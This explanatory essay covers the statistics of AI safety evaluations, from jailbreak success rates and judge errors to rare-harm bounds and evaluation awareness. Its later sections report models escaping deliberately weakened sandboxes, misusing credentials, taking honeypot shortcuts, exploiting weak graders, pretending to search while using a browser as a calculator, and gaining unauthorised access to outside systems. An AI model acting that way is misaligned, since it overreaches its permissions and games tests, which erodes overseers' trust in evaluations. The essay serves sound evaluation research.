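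The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite published results in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attack methods on three small open models with 50 requests. One method had a success rate of 96.0% when a keyword check counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model graded whether the response was specific and convincing. It ranked first of the eight by the keyword check and last by the language model's grades. The researchers read 50 of the method's responses from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request.

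Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge's errors will be counted as successful attacks. If a model always refuses and the judge mistakes 1% of refusals for compliance, independently each time, then 100 attempts at each request will produce at least one apparent success on about 63% of requests.

Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2, an older open model. With one attempt per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 attempts per request, the keyword check counted all 50 requests as successes, a trained classifier counted 40, and the language model judge counted 25. One of the researchers read the responses informally and counted about 21. Repeated attempts therefore seem to have exposed real failures, but the keyword check overcounted them by more than a factor of two.

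The requests themselves may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests from Junjie Chu and colleagues, who had reported that models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and be clearly acceptable in two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe, and adding more requests of the same kind would not strengthen that evidence.

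### Safety scores under different formats and scaffolds

The test's format and the *scaffold* (the software around a model) can also change a safety score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured both effects on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, appropriate refusal and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users to please them). It did not measure attack success. Six models answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

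| Setup | Safe responses | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 75.9% | |
| One agent with simple tools | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| A second agent as critic | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Question split into parts | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

The first two scaffolds in the table had practically no effect on the average. Gringras had set a margin of 2 points in advance, and the 90% intervals for both differences lay entirely inside it. This is much better evidence of no effect than a non-significant result. But some changes offset each other in the average. The critic raised truthfulness scores by 4.1 points but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions whose answer was in the text.

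The scaffold that split up the questions usually removed the multiple-choice options before passing the parts on. In a follow-up with 200 questions and five models, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none for the fifth. Much of the drop may therefore come from this change to the test. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was one of the models tested, but excluding it still left a drop of 5.6 points.

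The effect of this scaffold also varied between models. On the sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. The average over five models rose by only 0.4 points, so a developer could not have predicted either model's result from it.

A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions, using five models and 4,400 responses. The open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. On a control test of factual recall, the difference was −1.0 points and not significant. That test had only ten questions, however, and the interval ran from −16 to +15. A program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones, so the differences combine the effects of format and scoring.

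The format also changed which model looked best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% with multiple choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% with open-ended answers. Adding more questions in either format would make that format's ranking more precise, but it wouldn't show which ranking describes the models' behaviour in use.

### What developers would have to disclose

Readers can't check for these problems if developers publish only the final rate. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. They say that reports on refusal rates typically withhold the requests and the instructions to raters, and that summaries of expert attacks almost never include the protocol. They don't count how often these omissions occur.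 They also cite a 2025 index that gave AI developers an average transparency score of 40 out of 100.

The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside organisations ran their own evaluations. But key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims.

They propose that the machine learning conference NeurIPS require authors to list each safety claim, the exact system and test conditions behind it, and its uncertainty. Authors would release the evidence publicly if that were safe. Otherwise, a confidential panel would review it. If confidential review were also impossible, authors could mention the result as context but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

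The main objection to full disclosure is that test materials on biological weapons or cyberattacks could help someone cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that expert panels already review sensitive medical and security research in confidence. They acknowledge that materials could leak and that the few qualified reviewers may have ties to the developers. Their safeguards include fixed terms for panel members, a ban on reviewing recent collaborators, and logs of who has seen the materials. NeurIPS lacks the secure infrastructure and legal agreements for such reviews, so they suggest starting with at most five papers a year.

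Much of the information missing from reports of attack success rates is safe to publish. A developer can usually give the number of attempts, the definition of success and the judge's error rates for each model without revealing any requests. However, reproducibility alone does not make a comparison valid, since another laboratory that used the judge from the 46% and 60% example would find the same false difference.

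### When a lower rate supports a claim of safety

Suppose evaluators send the same 400 harmful requests to two models, with ten attempts per request and the same rule for success. At least one attempt succeeds on 120 requests (30%) for model A and 80 (20%) for model B. If 60 requests succeed only against A and 20 only against B, McNemar's test gives (40 − 1)²/80 = 19.0, far above the threshold of 3.84, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

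Errors by the judge could still account for most of the gap. If the judge marks 1% of A's refusals as successes and makes no other errors, ten attempts will produce a false success on 9.6% of the requests that A always refuses. A's true rate would then be about 23%, and its gap with B would shrink from 10 points to less than 3. Evaluators can rule this out by having people check a random sample of each model's responses, including those the judge marked as refusals.

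If the gap remains after that check, it supports the claim that B is less likely than A to comply with requests of this kind within ten attempts. A claim about persistent attackers would require success rates over more attempts, and a claim about a finished product would require testing both models in the scaffolds that customers use. The test must also be able to distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a procedure that succeeds equally often against both provides no evidence about which kind of model was tested.

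Even a valid difference in rates measures only part of safety. The rate counts a mildly improper answer the same as a dangerous one, so B could comply less often but do more harm when it does. The rate also ignores refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused every request would have a rate of zero.

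## Safety tests that find no failures

Developers often present a safety test with no failures as evidence that a model is safe to release. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, for example, it reported that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards.

A model that rarely fails can show no failures in a short test because of sampling noise. More independent trials reduce this problem, but they don't reduce the bias that arises if the test's requests differ from those of real users or if the judge overlooks harmful answers.

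### The rule of three

If a model fails each of n independent trials with probability p, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all *n* independent safety tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this *rule of three* for medical research in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have performed more than 30 operations. The rule approximates the exact one-sided Clopper-Pearson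 bound.

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/520, or 0.58%, so it could still fail on about 5,800 of every million similar requests. If the judge detects only 80% of harmful answers, the bound rises to 0.72%.

The upper bound on Astra's true failure rate also depends on the number of trials. With no failures, it would be 14% after 20 trials and 0.3% after 1,000. But even 20 trials without a failure would be convincing evidence that Astra fails less often than the older model, since a model with a 48% failure rate would pass all 20 trials only about twice in a million attempts.

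The upper bound is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, so it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds exaggerates the risk further. Suppose a model passes 520 prompts in each of ten harm categories. The average of the ten bounds is 0.58%, but pooling all 5,200 trials gives an upper bound of 0.058% on the average rate. A Bayesian estimate avoids this problem but needs a prior, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different default priors can lead to conflicting advice. After 520 trials without a failure, the expected failure rate is 0.19% with a uniform prior and half that with the Jeffreys prior, another common default.

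### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur measures the strength of a clean result with a *likelihood ratio*, the chance of that result if the model is risky divided by its chance if the model is safer. With harm rates p₁ for the risky model and p₀ for the safer one, the ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is risky by Λ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 is no evidence at all.

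A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05% would pass them 77% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. For someone who had considered the two rates equally likely, passing the test would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate would fall from 50% to 7%.

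Kaur also uses a more familiar standard, under which a model with the higher rate must have less than a 5% chance of passing the whole test. At a rate of 1%, this takes 299 prompts, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. This standard is weaker than it sounds, because after 299 clean prompts the likelihood ratio between 1% and 0.5% is still 0.22, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 595 prompts. The table gives the number of clean, independent prompts that each standard requires. The last three columns compare each harm rate with a rate half as large.

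| Harm rate | 5% standard | Odds halved | Odds cut tenfold | Odds cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How strong the evidence from a safety test must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and initially thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. To justify release, the test result must cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. AdvBench is too small for that, even at a harm rate of 1%.

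Kaur works for APIsec, a security company that might benefit if developers relied less on public benchmarks. However, recalculating the figures in the table from the formulas gives the same numbers.

### The 100,000-trial boundary and the single failure

Kaur then assumes that no developer can run more than 100,000 independent trials. To halve the odds between a harm rate p and half that rate, a clean result needs a p of at least

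p = log 2/(0.5 × 100,000) ≈ 0.0014%

or about one failure in 72,000 requests. For rarer harms, no clean result within the budget is strong enough, and Kaur argues that developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

The boundary depends on the assumptions behind it. It rises to 0.0046% if the result must cut the odds tenfold, and halves to 0.0007% if the safer model never fails. The budget can also vary, since OpenAI has run automated graders on about 700,000 real conversations with a single model.

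The paper's most surprising result is that one observed failure can carry less evidence than a clean sheet. The likelihood ratio for exactly one failure in n trials is

(p₁/p₀) × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻¹

For 520 prompts and failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.15 for a single failure and 0.07 for no failures. Kaur measures evidence by the logarithm of the ratio, and on that scale the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as the single failure. Both ratios are below 1, so a single failure also favours the lower rate. A model would fail 5.2 times on average at the 1% rate and 2.6 times at the 0.5% rate, so one failure is closer to the average for the lower rate.

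A clean result and a single failure favour different rates only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%. At 0.2%, a clean result multiplies the odds of the lower rate by 1.7, while a single failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.2. Below 0.13%, the failure is the stronger evidence. For very rare harms, a clean result provides almost no evidence, but one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. A reproducible failure also shows that the model is capable of the harmful behaviour, which no number of refusals can rule out.

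### AdvBench's near-duplicates

All these formulas assume independent trials, but many of AdvBench's 520 prompts are rewordings of one another. *HarmBench* (2024), a paper on another set of harmful requests, counts 58 distinct behaviours among them. *Intent Laundering* (2026) used an automatic measure of similarity and found that over 45% of the prompts were nearly identical to others. At a looser threshold, about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K's mathematics problems.

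If a model always treats rewordings alike, the test amounts to 58 trials, and the upper bound after a clean result is 5.0% instead of 0.58%. In less extreme cases, Kaur suggests calculating an effective sample size:

n_eff = n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With nine prompts per group and a ρ of 0.5, the 520 prompts give about as much information as 104 independent ones. Adding more rewordings to the 58 groups can't raise the effective number above 58/ρ, or 116.

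Putting 104 into the rule of three gives a bound of about 2.9%. Kaur warns that this method is only rough and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate. With the same ρ, that model gives 1.8%. Evaluators can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every outcome is the same. They would have to estimate ρ from a model that sometimes fails, or report the full range of bounds from 0.58% to 5.0%.

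Replacing the duplicates with new requests would tighten the bound, but the bound would still apply only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.06 against the real queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

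### Tests that provoke more failures

A safety test needs fewer trials when unsafe models fail it much more often than safe ones do. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team tries once and fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. That is as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response would give for a harm rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. If the team would also succeed against 85% of safe models, the ratio is 0.67, which is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

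To measure the first of these rates, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol is a positive control for OpenAI's test, because its 48% failure rate shows that the test can provoke the failure. Kaur adds that even an attack campaign of a hundred messages counts as one trial, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones.

Evaluators can also sample many answers to the same request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Olmo-3-7B gave its most likely answer to each request, 0.3% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, 17.9% had produced at least one harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%.

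A language model judged the answers, so some of these failures may be false alarms, and false alarms add up over 10,000 samples. But if the judge's error rate was the same for every model, Olmo's result limits false alarms to about 18% of requests, far too few to explain Llama's 74%.

Sampling 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled k answers x₁, …, x_k from the altered model, and corrected for the change:

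estimate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the answer's probabilities under the original and altered models. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of them is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated harm rate is then 0.01%. In this ideal case, 500 samples from the altered model give a standard error of 13% of the estimate. Matching that precision by sampling from the original model would take more than 500,000 samples. In practice the ratios p/q vary, and Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

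The estimate is unbiased if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But if the altered model produces some of those answers very rarely, most runs will miss them and give an estimate that is too low. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, but left out requests whose samples contained no harm. This check therefore excluded their smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4.

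A low harm rate for one wording of a question may also be a poor predictor of the rate for another. Phi-4's estimated harm rate was about one in a million for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings.

Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. The method pauses generation at intervals and shifts more of the sampling budget to the partial answers that seem most likely to lead to harm.

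### Extrapolating from near misses

Another approach uses information that a pass-or-fail score discards. If a model refuses two requests but was much closer to answering one of them, the difference says something about the risk of the next million requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability p that each request would produce a harmful answer and extrapolated from the highest values:

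1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test, and for each one estimate the share S of requests that score higher.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the score of the riskiest of n requests, ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose the fitted line gives a harm probability of 0.06% for the riskiest request in 100 and 1.1% for the riskiest in 1,000. The scores for these probabilities are −2.0 and −1.5, so each tenfold increase in requests adds 0.5 to the score. The riskiest request in 100,000 should therefore have a score of −0.5, which corresponds to a harm probability of 19%.

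The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. For many distributions, the highest values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. They also assume that test and real requests come from the same distribution.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" mainly uses requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude wrote up to 100,000 requests for each substance. The paper uses 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any single request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing, it mostly measures the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer.

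The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A smaller experiment used sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Its average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

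*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) attributes the forecast errors to noise and bias. Noise in the highest few scores usually makes the forecast too high, which fits the earlier results, where only 34% of forecasts were too low. Bias may arise because the true relation curves away from the line, or because real use includes a rare, risky kind of request that the test lacks, which makes the forecast too low.

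One test of the forecasting method used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The test covered one dataset and one narrow kind of failure, but the errors made the models look safer than they were.

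Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their highest scores fall on a line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and 60, but they have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Using a different forecasting method instead would still require assumptions. The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) concludes that every method of extrapolation does.

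Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts of worst-case risk on unseen requests. Their test was easier because they randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it. Most requests therefore had rewordings in both sets, and the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

### Forecasts checked against real use

The best way to check a pre-release estimate is to compare it with the failure rate after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this for OpenAI's models. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last answer, and had the new model replace it. A language model then graded the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader measured the rates in real conversations.

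A safety test that finds no failures can be uninformative. OpenAI's usual test for extremist content, which uses difficult prompts from real conversations, gave a failure rate of 0.0% for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In real use, their failure rates were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 answers, respectively. Such tests can still detect failures when they are common enough. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, three models have perfect scores for extremism and a fourth has 0.925.

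The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the rates after release, per 100,000 answers. The last column assumes that nothing changed from GPT-5.2.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate | Simulation | Previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
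| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

In the last row, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation underestimated how often this happens by a factor of 21. The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

The preregistered test did not show that the simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rates (p = 0.66). The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer can't know before release which rates will change that much. The forecasts in the table come from a version of the simulation that the team improved after GPT-5.4's release, though before it had looked at the real rates. The forecasts made before release did no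 better on the same test (p = 0.64).

Most of the largest errors were biases. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again, the rates still differed from those in real use, so changes in what users asked could not be the cause. They suspect the cause was differences between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. Without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Comparing the forecast with the real rate can't reveal mistakes the grader makes in both settings, because those affect both rates alike.

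Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test with public conversations. Using 100,000 of these from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

In the same study, an automated audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.4 per 100,000, but it assumes that the audit would detect even a single case. Williams and colleagues assumed instead that the audit would detect any kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. Their bound is 2.9 per 100,000, about seven times as high.

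OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as importance sampling does. This approach would still miss failures that arise only when people use a new model in ways they never used the old one.

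## Safety tests that a model may recognise

A safety test predicts a model's behaviour after release only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. The resulting error is a bias, because running more trials does not make the model less suspicious. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, had the lowest rate of misbehaviour among five Claude models on one safety test. It also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than Anthropic's earlier models.

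### From 39% to 3.1%

AI agents often work in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks they can reach. Anthropic put its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes and measured how often they used credentials or files from outside. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the test included more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the models could solve only by escaping.

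*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes what appears to be the same test with a stricter count. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the researchers built 26 sandboxes, each with a misconfiguration or an easily found flaw, and gave the model routine maintenance tasks. Some prompts urged the model to look everywhere or stressed urgency, but none gave it permission to leave the sandbox. Under Siren, an action counts as misuse only if every reasonable reading of the task would forbid it.

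| Model | Used outside resources | Misused them (Siren) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

If each model ran 1,800 scenarios, the standard error of the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is

√((0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967)/1,800) = 0.6 points

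The observed difference of 0.2 points, or about four scenarios, is no evidence that either model is safer. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is 36 points, with a standard error of 1.2. Scenarios that share a sandbox are not independent, but even if each of the 26 sandboxes counted as a single observation, the fall would still be about 3.5 standard errors. Sampling noise can't explain a fall that large, so Mythos 5.2 does behave better than Mythos 5 on this test.

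### Behaviour under test and behaviour in use

The estimand is the model's behaviour in deployment, but the sample consists of its behaviour under test. The two differ even when the model does not suspect a test, because Anthropic wrote the scenarios to tempt it, and a model doing ordinary work rarely finds a useful password just outside a broken sandbox. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out that the Siren rates do not estimate how often misuse occurs in everyday use. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in use inside the company and found it working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

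A more suitable estimand is how often the model would misuse such an opportunity if one arose in real work. Suspicion can bias even this estimate. Let r be the share of test trials in which the model suspects a test, and s the share of comparable real situations in which it does. Let f₁ be its failure rate when it is suspicious and f₀ its failure rate when it is not. As the number of trials grows, the test result converges to rf₁ + (1 − r)f₀, but the rate in real use is sf₁ + (1 − s)f₀. The difference is

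bias = (r − s)(f₁ − f₀)

The bias is zero if the model is equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion makes no difference to what it does.

Suppose models are suspicious in 96% of test trials (r) and 10% of real opportunities (s). A model that fails 2% of the time when suspicious and 27% of the time otherwise will fail 3.0% of test trials and 24.5% of real opportunities. A model that fails 3.1% of the time when suspicious and 0.6% otherwise will also fail 3.0% of test trials, but only 0.85% of real opportunities. With 1,800 trials, the 95% interval for the test failure rate would be the same for both models, 3% plus or minus 0.8 points.

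### What 96% recognition allows

The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a model recognises 96% of 1,000 trials and fails 3% of all of them. There are then 40 unrecognised trials and 30 failures. If all the failures came from unrecognised trials, the failure rate there would be 30/40, or 75%. If none did, it would be zero. In general, with an overall failure rate f, the rate among unrecognised trials is at most

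f/(1 − r)

The range from 0 to 75% includes every rate that these two percentages allow, but doesn't show which rates are more likely. Evaluators could narrow it by reporting the failures in unrecognised trials separately. Even if all 40 of those trials had no failures, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to about 7.5%. The unrecognised scenarios may also be unusual in other ways, such as by offering less temptation.

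The 96% comes from a different test than the 3.1%, so combining them only illustrates the arithmetic. A model can also consider the possibility that it is being tested without concluding that it is, and it can reach that conclusion without changing its behaviour.

Siren's own figures give a much tighter bound. According to Clubic, the four most recent models voiced suspicion in 43% to 67% of scenarios. Even with the highest misuse rate (1.6%) and the highest suspicion rate (67%), misuse could occur in at most 1.6/33, or 4.8%, of the scenarios where a model voiced no suspicion.

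However, this calculation counts suspicion only when models put it into words. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized", and the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. If the true share in Siren were also 96%, the upper bound would rise from 4.8% to 40%.

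Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2's suspicion that they are being tested makes it harder to assess how they will perform in real-world conditions. According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, the company expects this difficulty to grow as models become more capable.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

The bias depends on f₁ − f₀, and the Siren results alone can't determine it. The recent models were more suspicious than Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, which voiced suspicion in 29% and 36% of scenarios, and they misused much less. O'Rahilly and Kaviani do not know whether the caution comes from suspicion or training.

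Voiced suspicion can't account for the whole fall. If models never misuse resources when they voice suspicion, Mythos 5 must have misused them in 36% to 40% of its other scenarios. At that rate, a model that voiced suspicion 67% of the time would misuse resources in 12% or 13% of all scenarios, far above the observed 1.6%. The rest of the fall must have another cause, such as better behaviour or unvoiced suspicion.

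Training could also have caused both changes separately. Mythos 5.2's use of outside resources fell during reinforcement learning, and *where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that awareness of tests rose steadily during the same kind of training in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. It also reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini voiced more awareness of being tested after training against scheming (the covert pursuit of hidden goals).

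A better design changes the model's belief about whether it is being tested and keeps the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a *honeypot*, a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. In half of the comparison, a line at the start of the prompt told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The result is relevant to Mythos 5.2 because Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

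| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | With the line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |

The drop of 27 points may understate the effect of recognition, because Fable 5.2 probably recognised some of the unlabelled trials too. If it recognised half of them and behaved in those as it did when the prompt included the line, it took the shortcut in 61% of the rest. But a line about measuring behaviour may also work as a reminder to behave well. Reminders can have large effects. When O'Rahilly and Kaviani described the sandbox and its rules in the prompt, models reached outside it 68% to 96% less often. A third version of the honeypot prompt, with a reminder but no mention of a test, would help separate the two explanations.

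peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. The comparison used only one honeypot, so more runs would make the 27 points more precise without showing whether the effect holds elsewhere. Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 that nobody had designed as a trap, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. If so, its low honeypot score partly reflects skill at spotting honeypots.

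A smaller experiment found almost no effect. *What does Claude do when it knows you're watching?* compared Claude Opus 4.7's answers under different framings, with 150 responses to each. The average number of hedging phrases stayed between 0.39 and 0.40 per response. The model mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 7 of the 150 responses to a threatening framing, and never under the control or neutral framings. But if hedging phrases occur independently at random, the 95% interval for a difference between two framings is about ±0.14 phrases, so the experiment could have missed a change of a third. Hedging is also a poor guide to whether a model would take a harmful action such as stealing a password.

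Some models may behave worse when they suspect a test. In Vending-Bench, a simulated business that an AI agent runs, Claude Fable 5 often justified misconduct on the grounds that nobody real would suffer. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes it calling price-fixing unethical "even in a simulation" and then pursuing it anyway. According to the Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), O'Rahilly has said that in other experiments at Anthropic, Claude sometimes kept to limits better when it took the situation as real. The article gives no effect size. If the same pattern holds for Siren, its measured rates of breaking limits are too high.

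A model that wrongly believes it is being tested can also cause real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. These incidents show that s is not always zero, but not what the models would have done if they had known that the systems were real.

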